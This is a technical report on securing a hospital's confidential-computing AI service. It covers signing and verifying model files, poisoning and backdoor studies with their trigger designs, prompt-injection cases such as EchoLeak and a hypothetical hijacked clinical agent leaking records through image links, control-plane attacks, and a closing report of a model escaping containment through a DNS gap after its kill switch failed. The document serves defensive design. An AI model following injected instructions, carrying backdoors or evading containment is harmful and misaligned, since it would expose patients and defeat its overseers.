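| Tokenizer | 2718 | 02 |
| Prompt template | 1618 | 66 |

Joined together, the hashes make the manifest 730266, whose own hash is 50. The supplier has a private number, 107, and has published two others, 3 and 187. To sign, it computes 50¹⁰⁷, divides by 187 and publishes the remainder, 118. The VM checks the model in three steps:

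1. It hashes each file and compares the result with the manifest.
2. It hashes the manifest and gets 50.
3. It computes 118³ and divides by 187. The remainder is also 50, so the signature is valid.

If the host changes the last digit of the weights from 9 to 8, their hash becomes 72 and step 1 fails. If the host corrects the manifest to match, the manifest's hash becomes 41, but the signature still gives 50. To make a new signature, the host would need the private number, which is impractical to work out for keys of realistic length. The VM should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest, because otherwise an attacker could add one.

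Checking a large model needn't be slow. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed the hashing of 140 GB of files, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hashing the files during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, because the disk was much slower than the hashing. Hashing them afterwards required reading everything again, which raised the total time from 37 minutes to 57.

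Kliukovkin also proposes rules for the check. It must fail closed when a signature is missing as well as when one is wrong, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The same attacker can then stop the model from starting, a tradeoff Kliukovkin accepts. The verifier also needs to know which version to expect, because old signatures stay valid.

The supplier can solve this by putting the expected manifest hash inside the guest image. The processor measures the image, so the measurement also identifies the exact model. Each new model requires a new image and a new approval, but the hospital wants to approve each version anyway. The VM should hash the weights as it copies them into private memory. If it checked them on the host's disk and read them again later, the host could swap them in between.

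### What a signature leaves out

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) explains that a signature ties a piece of software to its producer. If an attacker controls the training machine and alters the weights before the supplier signs them, the signature will be genuine and every later check will succeed. Locking the signing key in special hardware doesn't help, because the supplier itself signs the altered file. The hash of the checkpoint doesn't help either if the compromised machine computed it.

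Conversion creates another gap. People often run a quantized copy of a model, which stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Someone other than the model's maker usually does the conversion. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

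The researchers then tried to repeat the conversion for four collections that published more detail than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in a popular 4-bit format. After working out two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight target files on x86 processors, the most common kind in servers. The missing details were the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. This tiny difference in rounding can change which 4-bit value the converter stores. One choice of the compiler setting gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

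A dishonest converter can alter a model and put its own valid signature on the result. Repeating the conversion would reveal the change, but not an attack in which somebody designs the original weights to misbehave only after an honest conversion. The hospital should therefore test the quantized model it will use rather than rely on results for the full-precision version.

### Model files that run code

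Pickle, a Python format that many older model files use, is the best-known model format that can carry program code. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding data, and one of these instructions makes Python call a function that the file names. A harmless file uses this instruction to create a table of numbers. A malicious file can instead name the function that runs operating-system commands, so that a command runs before the model answers any questions. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) includes pickle-based loading in its examples of vulnerable machine-learning software.

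In a confidential VM, the attacker's code would run next to decrypted records, where the cloud provider couldn't see it. The VM's measurement wouldn't change, because the file arrives after the VM starts. The VM must therefore check the file's signature before opening it.

Safer formats contain only data. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers without running any code from the file. A bug in the loader could still let a malformed file take control, as malformed images did in LogoFAIL. Some models also come with separate Python files, and prompt templates are often small programs. These belong in the guest image, where the hospital can review them. A safe format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

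### How few documents can poison a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). Researchers had assumed so, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

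The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no difference. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

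An outsider could get documents into the training data by posting comments on public web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of success by simulating the process on stored pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. When they replaced these with poisoned text, 71.9% survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove poor-quality documents. The chance for a random page is therefore

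0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%,

so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need to post on only about 6,300, assuming that the crawler visits them all.

Making a model output gibberish is a crude goal, though, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Two studies from 2026 tested this for other behaviours, and their results differ for large models.

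In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned data, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. A file path containing a particular company's name triggered a backdoor that made the agent download and run a program from the attacker. The largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Scores on ordinary tests were within one point of a clean model's, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

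Graf and colleagues instead taught models to favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The two studies used different behaviours, measures and training methods, so it isn't clear which trend would hold for a much larger medical model.

The figure of 250 documents also shouldn't be applied to subtler attacks. Hu and colleagues' main result required about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, a single 4-billion-weight model produced the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. This still shows that later training on clean data can't be relied on to remove a backdoor.

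The hospital's staff may have an easier way to poison the model than through the web. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, which draws on other researchers' experiments, warns that one insider could add a few hundred poisoned examples over weeks or months. If the supplier fine-tunes its model on examples from the hospital, the poisoned ones don't have to get past a web crawler's filters.

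### Retrieval stores

A retrieval store is a database from which a service selects passages to add to the model's prompt. If the supplier updates its store of drug guidelines every week, a measurement taken when the VM starts can't cover next week's guidelines. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, such databases are outside the attested area in a typical design, or only partly inside it. Somebody who controls the database could change one maximum dose, and the approved model would repeat the wrong figure. They could also plant instructions for the model in a passage.

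Signing each passage would reveal a changed dose, but the host could still withhold a passage containing a warning or return last year's version. It could also tamper with the search, which compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. Changing a passage's embedding can keep the passage out of the results while its text and signature remain valid.

A better design is to sign the whole store each week, text and embeddings together, and load it into the confidential VM. For 100,000 passages with 1,024 numbers each, at two bytes per number, the embeddings take

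100,000 × 1,024 × 2 = 204,800,000 bytes,

or about 0.2 GB, which fits easily. The VM can then search its own private memory, and the host can't interfere with the results.

The host could still give a restarted VM an old copy of the store. The VM can't rely on its own disk to record which version is newest, because the host can restore an old copy of the disk too. The hospital's application should therefore send the expected version number whenever it connects, and the VM should answer only from that version.

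Patient records change all day, so weekly copies won't work for them. The records stay on the hospital's own servers, where their integrity depends on who can edit them and on a log of every edit.

### Training records made inside a TEE

The software industry already has several kinds of records of where a program came from. A bill of materials lists what a product contains but not the process that produced it (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026). A record in the SLSA format covers the process, including the builder's identity, the instructions, the settings and hashes of the components used (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026). Sigstore, a free signing service, keeps a public log of who signed what, but the log doesn't show which site distributed the file (*Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, 2026).

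A compromised machine can write false records in any of these formats. Spoczynski and colleagues therefore run each stage of a model's production inside a TEE. The TEE signs a record containing hashes of all the stage's inputs and outputs, and of the records for those inputs. If a contractor substitutes a dataset, the wrong hash appears in the chain. In preliminary tests on two small models, this slowed training by less than 8%.

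Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the TEE has to read examples from the host's disk in random order, and the host could change one at any time. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) hashes each example as the TEE reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the order. If it simply added them, hashes of 12, 45 and 8 would give 65 in any order, and replacing the 45 with 46 would give 66. Plain addition would be too easy to cheat, so the real system uses a function designed to prevent two different datasets from giving the same result.

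The researchers report that these records add less than 11% overhead to common operations, compared with confidential computing without them. Combined with the highest loss of training speed that Asad and Grunseid measured for confidential computing itself, this would stretch a 100-hour run to about 128 hours. That seems acceptable for fine-tuning on one server. Training a large model from scratch takes many servers, and confidential mode slows the traffic between them, so the chain of records will often start with a base model whose training nobody attested.

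These records also don't cover an attacker who breaks into the TEE and changes the weights after the system has hashed them. EVOLVE, from Chantasantitam and colleagues' paper on output lineage, tries to address this by checking a program's writes to memory as it runs. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for a decision tree, a very simple model, and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. These results are little help in estimating the slowdown for a large language model on GPUs.

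Even a perfect record proves only which data the supplier used. It doesn't show whether any of that data was poisoned to plant a backdoor. Once somebody identifies the poisoned documents, though, the supplier can use the record to find every model that trained on them.

The records also have to remain believable for years. An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key, as in TEE.fail, could forge a record of training that never happened. Publishing each record in a public log as soon as the training ends makes it much harder to add a backdated one.

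### Checks for the hospital

Before approving a model, the hospital should confirm that:

- The guest image contains the expected manifest hash, and the VM refuses to load the model if any file is missing, altered or unlisted.
- The weights are in a format that contains only data, and all the code is in the guest image.
- The supplier has named the base model and provided a record of the fine-tuning, made inside a TEE.
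- Two people approve any training examples that the hospital contributes, and a log shows who wrote each one.
- The guidelines arrive as a signed weekly copy, and the hospital's application specifies the version.

The hospital should then test the quantized model inside the confidential VM, and repeat the tests after every update. The number of questions matters. If a model gives dangerous advice on 2% of questions about chest pain, 150 independent questions have a

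1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of exposing it at least once. For a backdoor, the same calculation gives almost no protection, because the model answers every question correctly unless the trigger happens to be in it.

For high-risk questions, the hospital could compare the answer with one from a second supplier's model and show the doctor any disagreement. The two models must be built on different base models, since a shared base could give both the same backdoor. Both may still have learned from the same poisoned web pages, so the service should also show the guideline passage behind each recommended dose, taken directly from the signed store. The doctor can then check the figure without relying on either model.

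## Limiting what schedulers and agents can do

A sound model on a sound server is still controlled by the orchestration layer. In the hospital's service, that layer consists of the cloud provider's scheduler, which starts the model, and the agent that looks up records for the doctor. An attacker can take over the scheduler by stealing an administrator's account, and may be able to take over the agent just by putting a sentence in a referral letter.

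### What a cluster administrator can normally do

The provider's scheduler is part of Kubernetes, which groups containers into pods and runs them on servers called nodes. The Kubernetes control plane tells the nodes what to start and stop. Middleton (2025) points out in *Does Confidential Computing work with Containers?* that this ability amounts to remote code execution, which is about the most dangerous power an attacker can have.

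One easy way for an administrator to reach a customer's data is through Secrets, the built-in Kubernetes store for passwords and keys. Kubernetes keeps Secrets unencrypted by default, according to its documentation. Anyone allowed to create a pod in a namespace, a division of the cluster, can use that pod to read every Secret there. Some of these rights are hard to revoke because members of one built-in group skip every permission check, even after losing their assigned roles, according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*.

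The other way is `kubectl exec`, a command that administrators use to investigate faults. The control plane passes an instruction to the node, which starts a new program inside the customer's running container and sends back the output.

A confidential VM doesn't block this on its own. The processor hides the VM's memory from the host, but the new program runs inside the VM and can read it. In *ENCLAVEX*, a June 2026 study of combined CPU and GPU protection, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues note that an administrator who enters this way effectively has root access inside the VM.

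How much this matters depends on who runs the control plane. Middleton, who works for Intel, distinguishes four arrangements.

| What confidential computing isolates | Example | Control plane's power over the workload | Extra work for the customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One program, in an SGX enclave | Gramine, Occlum | Some influence over its settings and surroundings | Repackaging the program |
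| One pod, in its own confidential VM | Confidential Containers | Only what a policy allows | Using a modified orchestration system |
| The whole cluster, including the control plane | Constellation | Full, but the customer runs it | Running Kubernetes |
| The nodes only | Managed services from Microsoft and Google | Full, and the provider runs it | Almost none |

The hospital can't use SGX because its model needs GPUs in confidential mode. It also has no staff to run Kubernetes, so protecting only the nodes would put the provider's administrators back in the trusted computing base. The hospital therefore needs one confidential VM for each pod.

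### Checking requests inside the protected VM

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that gives each pod its own confidential VM. A helper program in the VM carries out requests from the host, such as creating a container or running a command. It first checks each request against a policy. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* and Edgeless Systems' *Policies* explain how a hostile administrator is kept from changing the rules:

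1. The workload's owner writes the policy on a trusted computer. It lists the hash of each permitted image and the commands that may run.
2. When the VM starts, the host gives the processor a hash of the policy, and the processor includes that hash in its attestation evidence.
3. Software in the VM hashes the policy it received. If the two hashes differ, the pod doesn't start.
4. The VM downloads and unpacks the images itself, and rejects any whose hash isn't in the policy.
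5. The key broker compares the policy's hash with the approved one before it releases a key.

An administrator can still start the VM with a looser policy that permits `kubectl exec`, but that policy has a different hash, so the VM gets no keys. The hospital should therefore add the stricter policy's hash to its own checks and to the broker's release policy.

*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Confidential Containers attests only the VM's operating system and can't prove which containers are running. That seems too strong, because the evidence contains the hash of a policy that names the exact images, but the objection holds for a customer who never checks that hash. CNCF's *automating confidential containers coco infrastructure with kyverno* (2026) makes the application's owner responsible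 for verifying the images and the pod's specification, whatever tools the control plane uses to prepare them.

Yang and colleagues also object to how much memory a separate VM for each pod uses, which they estimate at about 2 GB. Their alternative puts several pods in one confidential VM. It admits privileged system software while the VM is being set up, then switches irreversibly to rejecting any pod that requests privileged access. This suits a company with dozens of small pods. The hospital runs one very large pod on each server, so it would save almost no memory. Another drawback is that pods sharing a VM also share a kernel.

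The policy protects the workload only if it is strict. The default policy in Red Hat's version allowed every request. Red Hat called this a significant risk, because customers might leave remote commands enabled by accident, and set out to replace it with a restrictive default. *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) likewise leaves users to decide whether anyone may start new processes and where the logs go.

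Even a strict policy has gaps. Edgeless Systems lists several in its product Contrast, which uses the same mechanism:

- The host can leave out a container entirely. If the supplier put a safety filter in a separate container, the host could start the model without it.
- The policy doesn't check the contents of extra storage attached to a container, including settings files that Kubernetes supplies.
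- Anyone who may list the pods can read the policy, which may contain passwords if the owner passed them to the program as settings.

The supplier can close the first two by putting the filter and the settings in the guest image, and the third by getting every password from the key broker.

### Releasing keys to the application

Schambach and colleagues add a barrier for the case where an administrator does get inside the VM. In ENCLAVEX, the key broker releases secrets to one application rather than to the whole VM, which is the practice in most designs.

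A small module in the VM's kernel lets a key service release secrets only to an approved application. The VM first proves its own state and that of its GPU to the key service, which gives the module a signing key. When the application starts, the module hashes it and signs the hash. If the hash matches the owner's policy, the key service sends the secrets to that application. An administrator's shell has a different hash, so it gets none. The module also disables the kernel's functions for dumping memory, because root could otherwise use them to copy the secrets out of the running application.

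The extra attestation added 0.015 seconds to the 1.16 seconds needed for the VM and GPU, and the team measured no additional slowdown while the model was answering. These tests didn't measure how well ENCLAVEX resists an administrator with root. Because the hardware was pre-production, the researchers skipped the usual signature check. They also installed the module's signing key by hand. ENCLAVEX doesn't encrypt the application's memory separately from the rest of the VM, so the protection depends on the guest kernel blocking every route that root might use. Two of the four authors also work for the company behind SCONE, the software that ENCLAVEX uses.

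It is better to keep administrators out with a strict policy and use application-level keys as a second barrier. The two aren't fully independent, because a flaw in the guest kernel could defeat both.

### A compromised scheduler at the hospital

Suppose an attacker steals a cluster administrator's account at the first site. The hospital and the supplier have a strict policy and check its hash.

| What the attacker tries | Result |
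| --- | --- |
| Read the cluster's Secrets | Finds no useful key, because the broker sends keys directly to the VM |
| Run a command in the model's pod | The helper program in the VM refuses |
| Start an altered image | The VM rejects the image, and if the attacker also changes the policy, the broker withholds the key |
| Move the pod to a server at home | The broker withholds the key because the processor isn't on its list |
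| Replace a settings file | Succeeds, unless the settings are in the guest image |
| Read the pod's logs | Succeeds if the policy permits it, so the model server must not log requests |
| Delete the pod, or never start it | Succeeds, and doctors get no answers from that site |

The assurances about secrecy and the model's identity therefore hold, but the assurance of answers within thirty seconds fails. A cluster administrator can usually also become root on the host by starting a privileged pod there. Root access makes attacks like TDXRay possible, so the hospital should treat a stolen administrator account as a compromise of the host's software.

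### Why a model can't enforce the boundary

The agent is harder to contain, because the attacker doesn't need an account. The developer's instructions, the doctor's question and any retrieved documents reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training makes the model more likely to follow some parts than others. But the model computes each new token from the whole sequence, and no step checks who wrote an earlier token before using it. An operating system can make such a check by comparing a program's permissions with a file's before it allows a write.

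In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. Signing the documents doesn't solve the problem because, as *When Agents Handle Secrets* notes, an authenticated source can still supply harmful instructions.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) showed that this can happen in a widely used product. The security company Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. The paper *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection in a production system, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) outlines it, an attacker sent the victim an email that contained instructions. Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions, collected other data it could access, and encoded the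 data in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it in its hosted service and reported no known attack on customers, so EchoLeak shows that such an attack is possible but doesn't establish how often one happens.

The leak was possible because Copilot read text from a stranger, had access to private data and could send something out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped it. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or alter a program, so a confidential VM running Copilot would have passed attestation throughout.

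Customers may not detect such a leak by monitoring their own networks. In ShadowLeak, a related 2025 attack, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send data from the user's inbox to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might leave no trace in the victim's browser or company network.

### Moving the decision outside the model

The model can't enforce the boundary, so ordinary code has to enforce it when the model tries to act. CaMeL, a 2025 design, is the best-known example. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describe its parts. Suppose a doctor asks the agent to find the new drug in a referral letter and check it against the patient's prescriptions.

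1. A planning model reads only the doctor's request. It writes a short program: fetch the letter, extract the drug's name, fetch the prescriptions, compare them.
2. A second model, which can't call any tools, reads the letter and returns a drug name.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

A sentence in the letter asking for the record to be emailed can make the second model return a wrong name, but it can't add an email step to the program. This protection is weaker when the plan has to depend on the letter, for example when the letter asks for whichever follow-up tests the specialist considers necessary.

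The hospital can use a simpler version, because its agent needs only a few tools and the hospital's application already performs the lookups. When a doctor opens a patient's file and asks a question, the application creates a credential that can read only that patient's record and expires after five minutes. The model can request a lookup, but it never sees the credential. The application checks the tool and every argument, attaches the credential, fetches the data and writes the log entry. It takes the patient's number from the doctor's screen, never from the model's output. If the doctor is allowed to open 3,000 records, this credential limits a hijacked agent to one of them, while the doctor's full rights would let it read them all.

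Checking the arguments is essential. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which puts the checks on a different machine from the agent, reports that a list of approved payees stopped the attack in its banking test. Checking identity didn't help, because the injected instruction and the user's real request both arrived under the user's identity. Identity checks would have the same problem with the hospital's agent, which always acts for a genuine doctor.

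### What the checks cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually measure these defences with *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases. *NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written rules into code that checks each tool call, and compares this code with AgentDojo's built-in defences, using the same model and the same attack for all of them.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
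| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.5% | None |
| Marking outside text as data | 36.5% | Almost none |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | Almost none |
| Offering only some of the tools | 11.8% | More than 16 points |
| *NOMOS* gate | No injection reached the attacker | 8.3 points |

The first two defences only instruct the model to be careful, so an injection that persuades the model still works. The gate's 8.3-point loss in performance is a rough estimate, because the test had only 48 ordinary runs and the loss amounts to four of them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found a similar loss, 8.6 points, for a different system of limits. That study's security test is also useful because it assumed a completely compromised model. The researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly, so the result depended mainly on the checks and hardly at all on the model's judgement.

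Newer models weaken the case for accepting this trade-off. On the evidence of the *aiAuthZ* test alone, the gate did more harm than good for two 2026 models. They resisted every attack without any defence, and the strict list of payees cut completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate payment to somebody new.

But that test had only 20 attacks for each condition, all in one fixed style. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks against each target. One recent model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, resisted more than 90% of the fixed attacks without help. Adding a filter that looks for injected text stopped the rest but lowered task completion by 35.1 points, and the generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) simulates an agent that has already been compromised by making part of it obey the injected text. With Claude Opus 4.7 and no policy,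 310 of 735 injections then succeeded. A model's resistance to injection is therefore useful, but it isn't a trust boundary.

The attacker must also be unable to influence the policy. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) fixes the policy before the agent reads any untrusted text. With ideal policies, none of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded. When a language model selected the policy and the attacker kept refining the wording of the attack, about 10% of the banking scenarios failed, though none did in the other three groups of tasks.

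The hospital should use the gate despite its drawbacks, which may be smaller than in these tests because most questions concern one patient and need the same few lookups. If the gate blocks a request, the application can ask the doctor to approve it. Narrow tasks are also safer. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an undefended older model, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

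All these figures describe attacks within one session. Chu found no benchmark that tests whether an agent follows an instruction stored in its memory weeks earlier. The hospital can avoid that risk by giving its agent no memory between questions.

### A hijacked agent at the hospital

Suppose a referral letter from an outside clinic contains hidden instructions for the agent to collect other patients' records, send them to a web address and advise the doctor to stop an essential drug. The doctor asks for a summary of the letter, and the model follows the hidden instructions.

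The model first requests another patient's record. The application refuses because the number differs from the one on the doctor's screen, and it logs the attempt. The model then looks for a way to send out the record it does have, but it has no email or web tool. A guideline search doesn't reach an outside company either, because the guideline store is inside the confidential VM.

The remaining way for data to leak is through the model's answer, which can include a link to an image with the patient's diagnosis encoded in the address. If the doctor's browser loads the image automatically, it sends the diagnosis to the attacker. This happens on the hospital's own network, where neither the confidential VM nor the check on tool calls can stop it. The application therefore has to remove links and remote images from every answer, and the firewall should block browsers in the wards from contacting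 unknown sites.

The bad advice reaches the doctor because the agent's job is to write answers, and rules about tools can't block that. The doctor's best protection is still the guideline passage beside the recommendation. The application should also warn the doctor that the agent has read a document from outside the hospital.

In this case the records stay secret and every lookup is in the log, but the answer is wrong. The matrix has no row for correct advice because none of its components can guarantee it.

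### What confidential computing adds to agents

Confidential computing protects an agent's context, credentials and tool requests from the people who run its servers. But as the survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* points out, it can't stop the agent from leaking that data after a prompt injection.

Omega, one of the systems in the survey, combines the two kinds of protection. It runs agents on AMD's SEV-SNP with confidential GPUs and checks a policy inside the protected area before each tool call, so the cloud provider can't switch off the checks. The hospital gets the same benefit by running its checks on its own servers.

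The survey identifies two further weaknesses. By restoring old data, as it could with the guideline store, a host might make an agent act on permission the hospital has since withdrawn. The application avoids this by holding the permissions itself. Even if every message is encrypted, the host can also see when an agent contacts other services and how many rounds a task takes, which may reveal that a case is unusual.

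Connections to tools need protection as well. Many companies connect agents to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP can't verify which permissions a tool's server has, and it mixes text from all connected servers in the model's context without recording the source. The survey cites tests of 847 attack scenarios in which these design choices raised the success rate of prompt injection by 23% to 41% compared with equivalent connections that didn't use MCP. A proposed extension, AttestMCP, adds verified permissions and authenticated messages, but an authenticated message can still contain harmful content.

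### Chains of agents on different machines

The largest gap arises when agents delegate work. Suppose the hospital's agent asks a pharmacy company's agent about a drug, and that agent queries a database run by a third firm. The hospital can check the pharmacy's machine, and the pharmacy can check the database's. Whether the hospital can trust the database depends on what the pharmacy checked, how recently, and whether it had authority to vouch for others. *When Agents Handle Secrets* reports that no current hardware directly supports such a chain, and that nobody has proposed a complete set of rules for combining the evidence.

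Even complete evidence would identify only the software at each step. The doctor's request travels along the chain as ordinary text, which each agent can misunderstand or rewrite. An injection can travel the same way. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes one that starts in a database and spreads from one agent to another.

The simplest answer is to avoid the chain. The hospital's application can contact the pharmacy's agent and the database separately, check each machine itself, and decide what each may receive. The delay is tolerable: Schambach and colleagues measured 1.18 seconds for a check with the verifier on the same server, and at that speed, checking five machines one after another would take about six of the thirty seconds that a doctor will wait. The application can also run these checks before the doctor asks anything.

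If the pharmacy's agent has to contact the database itself, the hospital can sign a statement of what the doctor's request permits, such as reading interactions for two named drugs until 14:05. The database checks the signature and allows only actions that both this statement and the pharmacy's permissions cover. An agent between the hospital and the database can narrow this permission but not widen it. It can still use the valid signature to ask about the wrong one of the two drugs.

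## Failing over and recovering without dropping protections

Most of the checks described so far depend on another running service: a verifier to assess evidence, a broker to release a key, or a log to record a lookup. An attacker who can't defeat a check may still be able to stop it from finishing. If the hospital then moves its work to a backup with weaker protections, the attacker has bypassed the check.

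Suppose the hospital and the supplier keep an ordinary server, without confidential computing, as a spare. NVIDIA trusts the platform operator for availability, since the operator can always refuse to launch the confidential VM. In the matrix, an attacker who takes over the host's software can only deprive the hospital of its thirty-second answers. With the spare, the same attacker can switch off the protected machine and wait for the records and weights to arrive at the unprotected one. The first three assurances then fail, even though nobody has broken the hardware.

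A backup should therefore have to pass the same release policy as the machine it replaces. Deciding what to do is harder when no machine can pass because the check isn't working.

### When a check can't be completed

A service that fails open continues as if the check had passed. This is almost never right for secret records, because nobody can take back a leaked record. The hospital can instead stop the service, limit it to less sensitive work, or rely on an earlier approval for a fixed time.

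| Assurance | Response when the check can't finish |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody outside the supplier can read the weights | The broker gives no key to a new machine. Machines that already have the key go on working for a fixed time |
| Nobody outside the hospital can read a record while the model works on it | The application goes on using a machine that passed within the last hour, and sends nothing to any other |
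| Every answer comes from the approved model version | The same, because the same evidence proves it |
| Every lookup leaves an entry in the log | The application writes to a second log on another of the hospital's servers, and stops lookups if that fails too |
| Nobody can alter the backup without the hospital noticing | The check can wait until somebody needs the backup, but nobody restores from it unchecked |
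| A doctor gets an answer within thirty seconds | The hospital offers a search of the drug guidelines, without the model |

The guideline search works as a substitute because the hospital can keep a copy of the signed weekly store on its own servers. A general chatbot on an ordinary cloud server would be worse, because doctors in a hurry would type patients' names into it.

An earlier approval should count only when the verifier doesn't reply, never when it refuses. But an attacker who controls the network can block a refusal so that it looks like no reply. The hour in the table is therefore also how long such an attacker can keep a bad machine in use.

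Failing closed is less disruptive for this hospital than it might seem, because the records are on its own servers and a doctor who gets no answer from the model can still open the record and read it. A hospital that let the model control an infusion pump would need a different table.

### How much downtime the checks add

Suppose the GPU servers, the verifier and the key broker each work 99.9% of the time, fail independently, and are all necessary for every answer. All three are working

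0.999³ ≈ 99.70%

of the time, which leaves about 26 hours of downtime in a year of 8,760 hours. Now add an independent replica of the verifier and another of the broker. Both copies of either one are down together only 0.001², or 0.0001%, of the time, so the service works

0.999 × 0.999999² ≈ 99.90%

of the time and is down for about 9 hours. Almost all of that comes from the GPU servers.

Splitting the key to the weights between the independent company and the supplier adds a fourth service to the chain. Without replicas, downtime rises to about 35 hours, so each organisation should run two copies of its half.

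Published figures show the same effect. OpenAI's status page recently listed ChatGPT's overall uptime as 99.26%, although none of its sixteen components was below 99.55%. Presumably the total counts the time when any component was down. The page also listed login for OpenAI's API at 99.98%. If both of the hospital's sites relied on one login service with that uptime, it would cause nearly two hours of downtime a year, which extra GPUs could not prevent.

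The 26-hour figure is too pessimistic for normal operation. A confidential VM keeps its key in private memory once it has started, so a broker outage does no harm until a machine restarts. But machines start during a failover, and an attacker who plans one can attack the broker at the same time. The hospital should keep the second site's VM running, attested and loaded with the weights, and split the daily load between the sites. Each site then needs enough GPUs for the whole load.

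### How long a revoked machine stays trusted

Revocation means withdrawing approval from a machine, key or image. It takes effect only when no component still holds the old approval. For example, a service's verifier might keep its copy of the revocation list for 24 hours, give each approved machine a one-hour token, and let the broker lend keys for 12 hours.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Monday 08:59 | The verifier downloads the revocation list |
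| Monday 09:00 | The provider finds that somebody has opened a server, and adds its processor to the list |
| Tuesday 08:58 | The verifier, still using Monday's list, gives the server a token |
| Tuesday 09:57 | The server exchanges the token for a 12-hour lease on the key |
| Tuesday 21:57 | The lease ends |

The delays add up because each approval can start just before the previous one expires, so the worst case is

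24 + 1 + 12 = 37 hours.

The hospital should start by downloading the list every 15 minutes, which would save almost 24 hours. Shortening the token's lifetime to five minutes would save less than an hour.

The lease is harder to shorten because it also keeps the service running when the broker is down. If the VM renews its lease when half of it remains, a 12-hour lease is guaranteed to cover a six-hour outage, but a one-hour lease is guaranteed to cover only 30 minutes. A lease also works only if the software holding the key stops using it when the lease ends. An attacker who has copied the key out of a compromised machine can keep using it.

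The hospital can protect its records much faster than the supplier can protect its weights. The hospital's application has its own list of approved processors, and once somebody removes a processor from the list, the application can close the connection and send nothing more. It shouldn't wait for Intel or AMD to revoke the machine. *TEE Anchor* provides a revocation list controlled by the owner, and checking it added no more than a millisecond.

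### An emergency stop at OpenAI

Some failures have to be stopped within seconds. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

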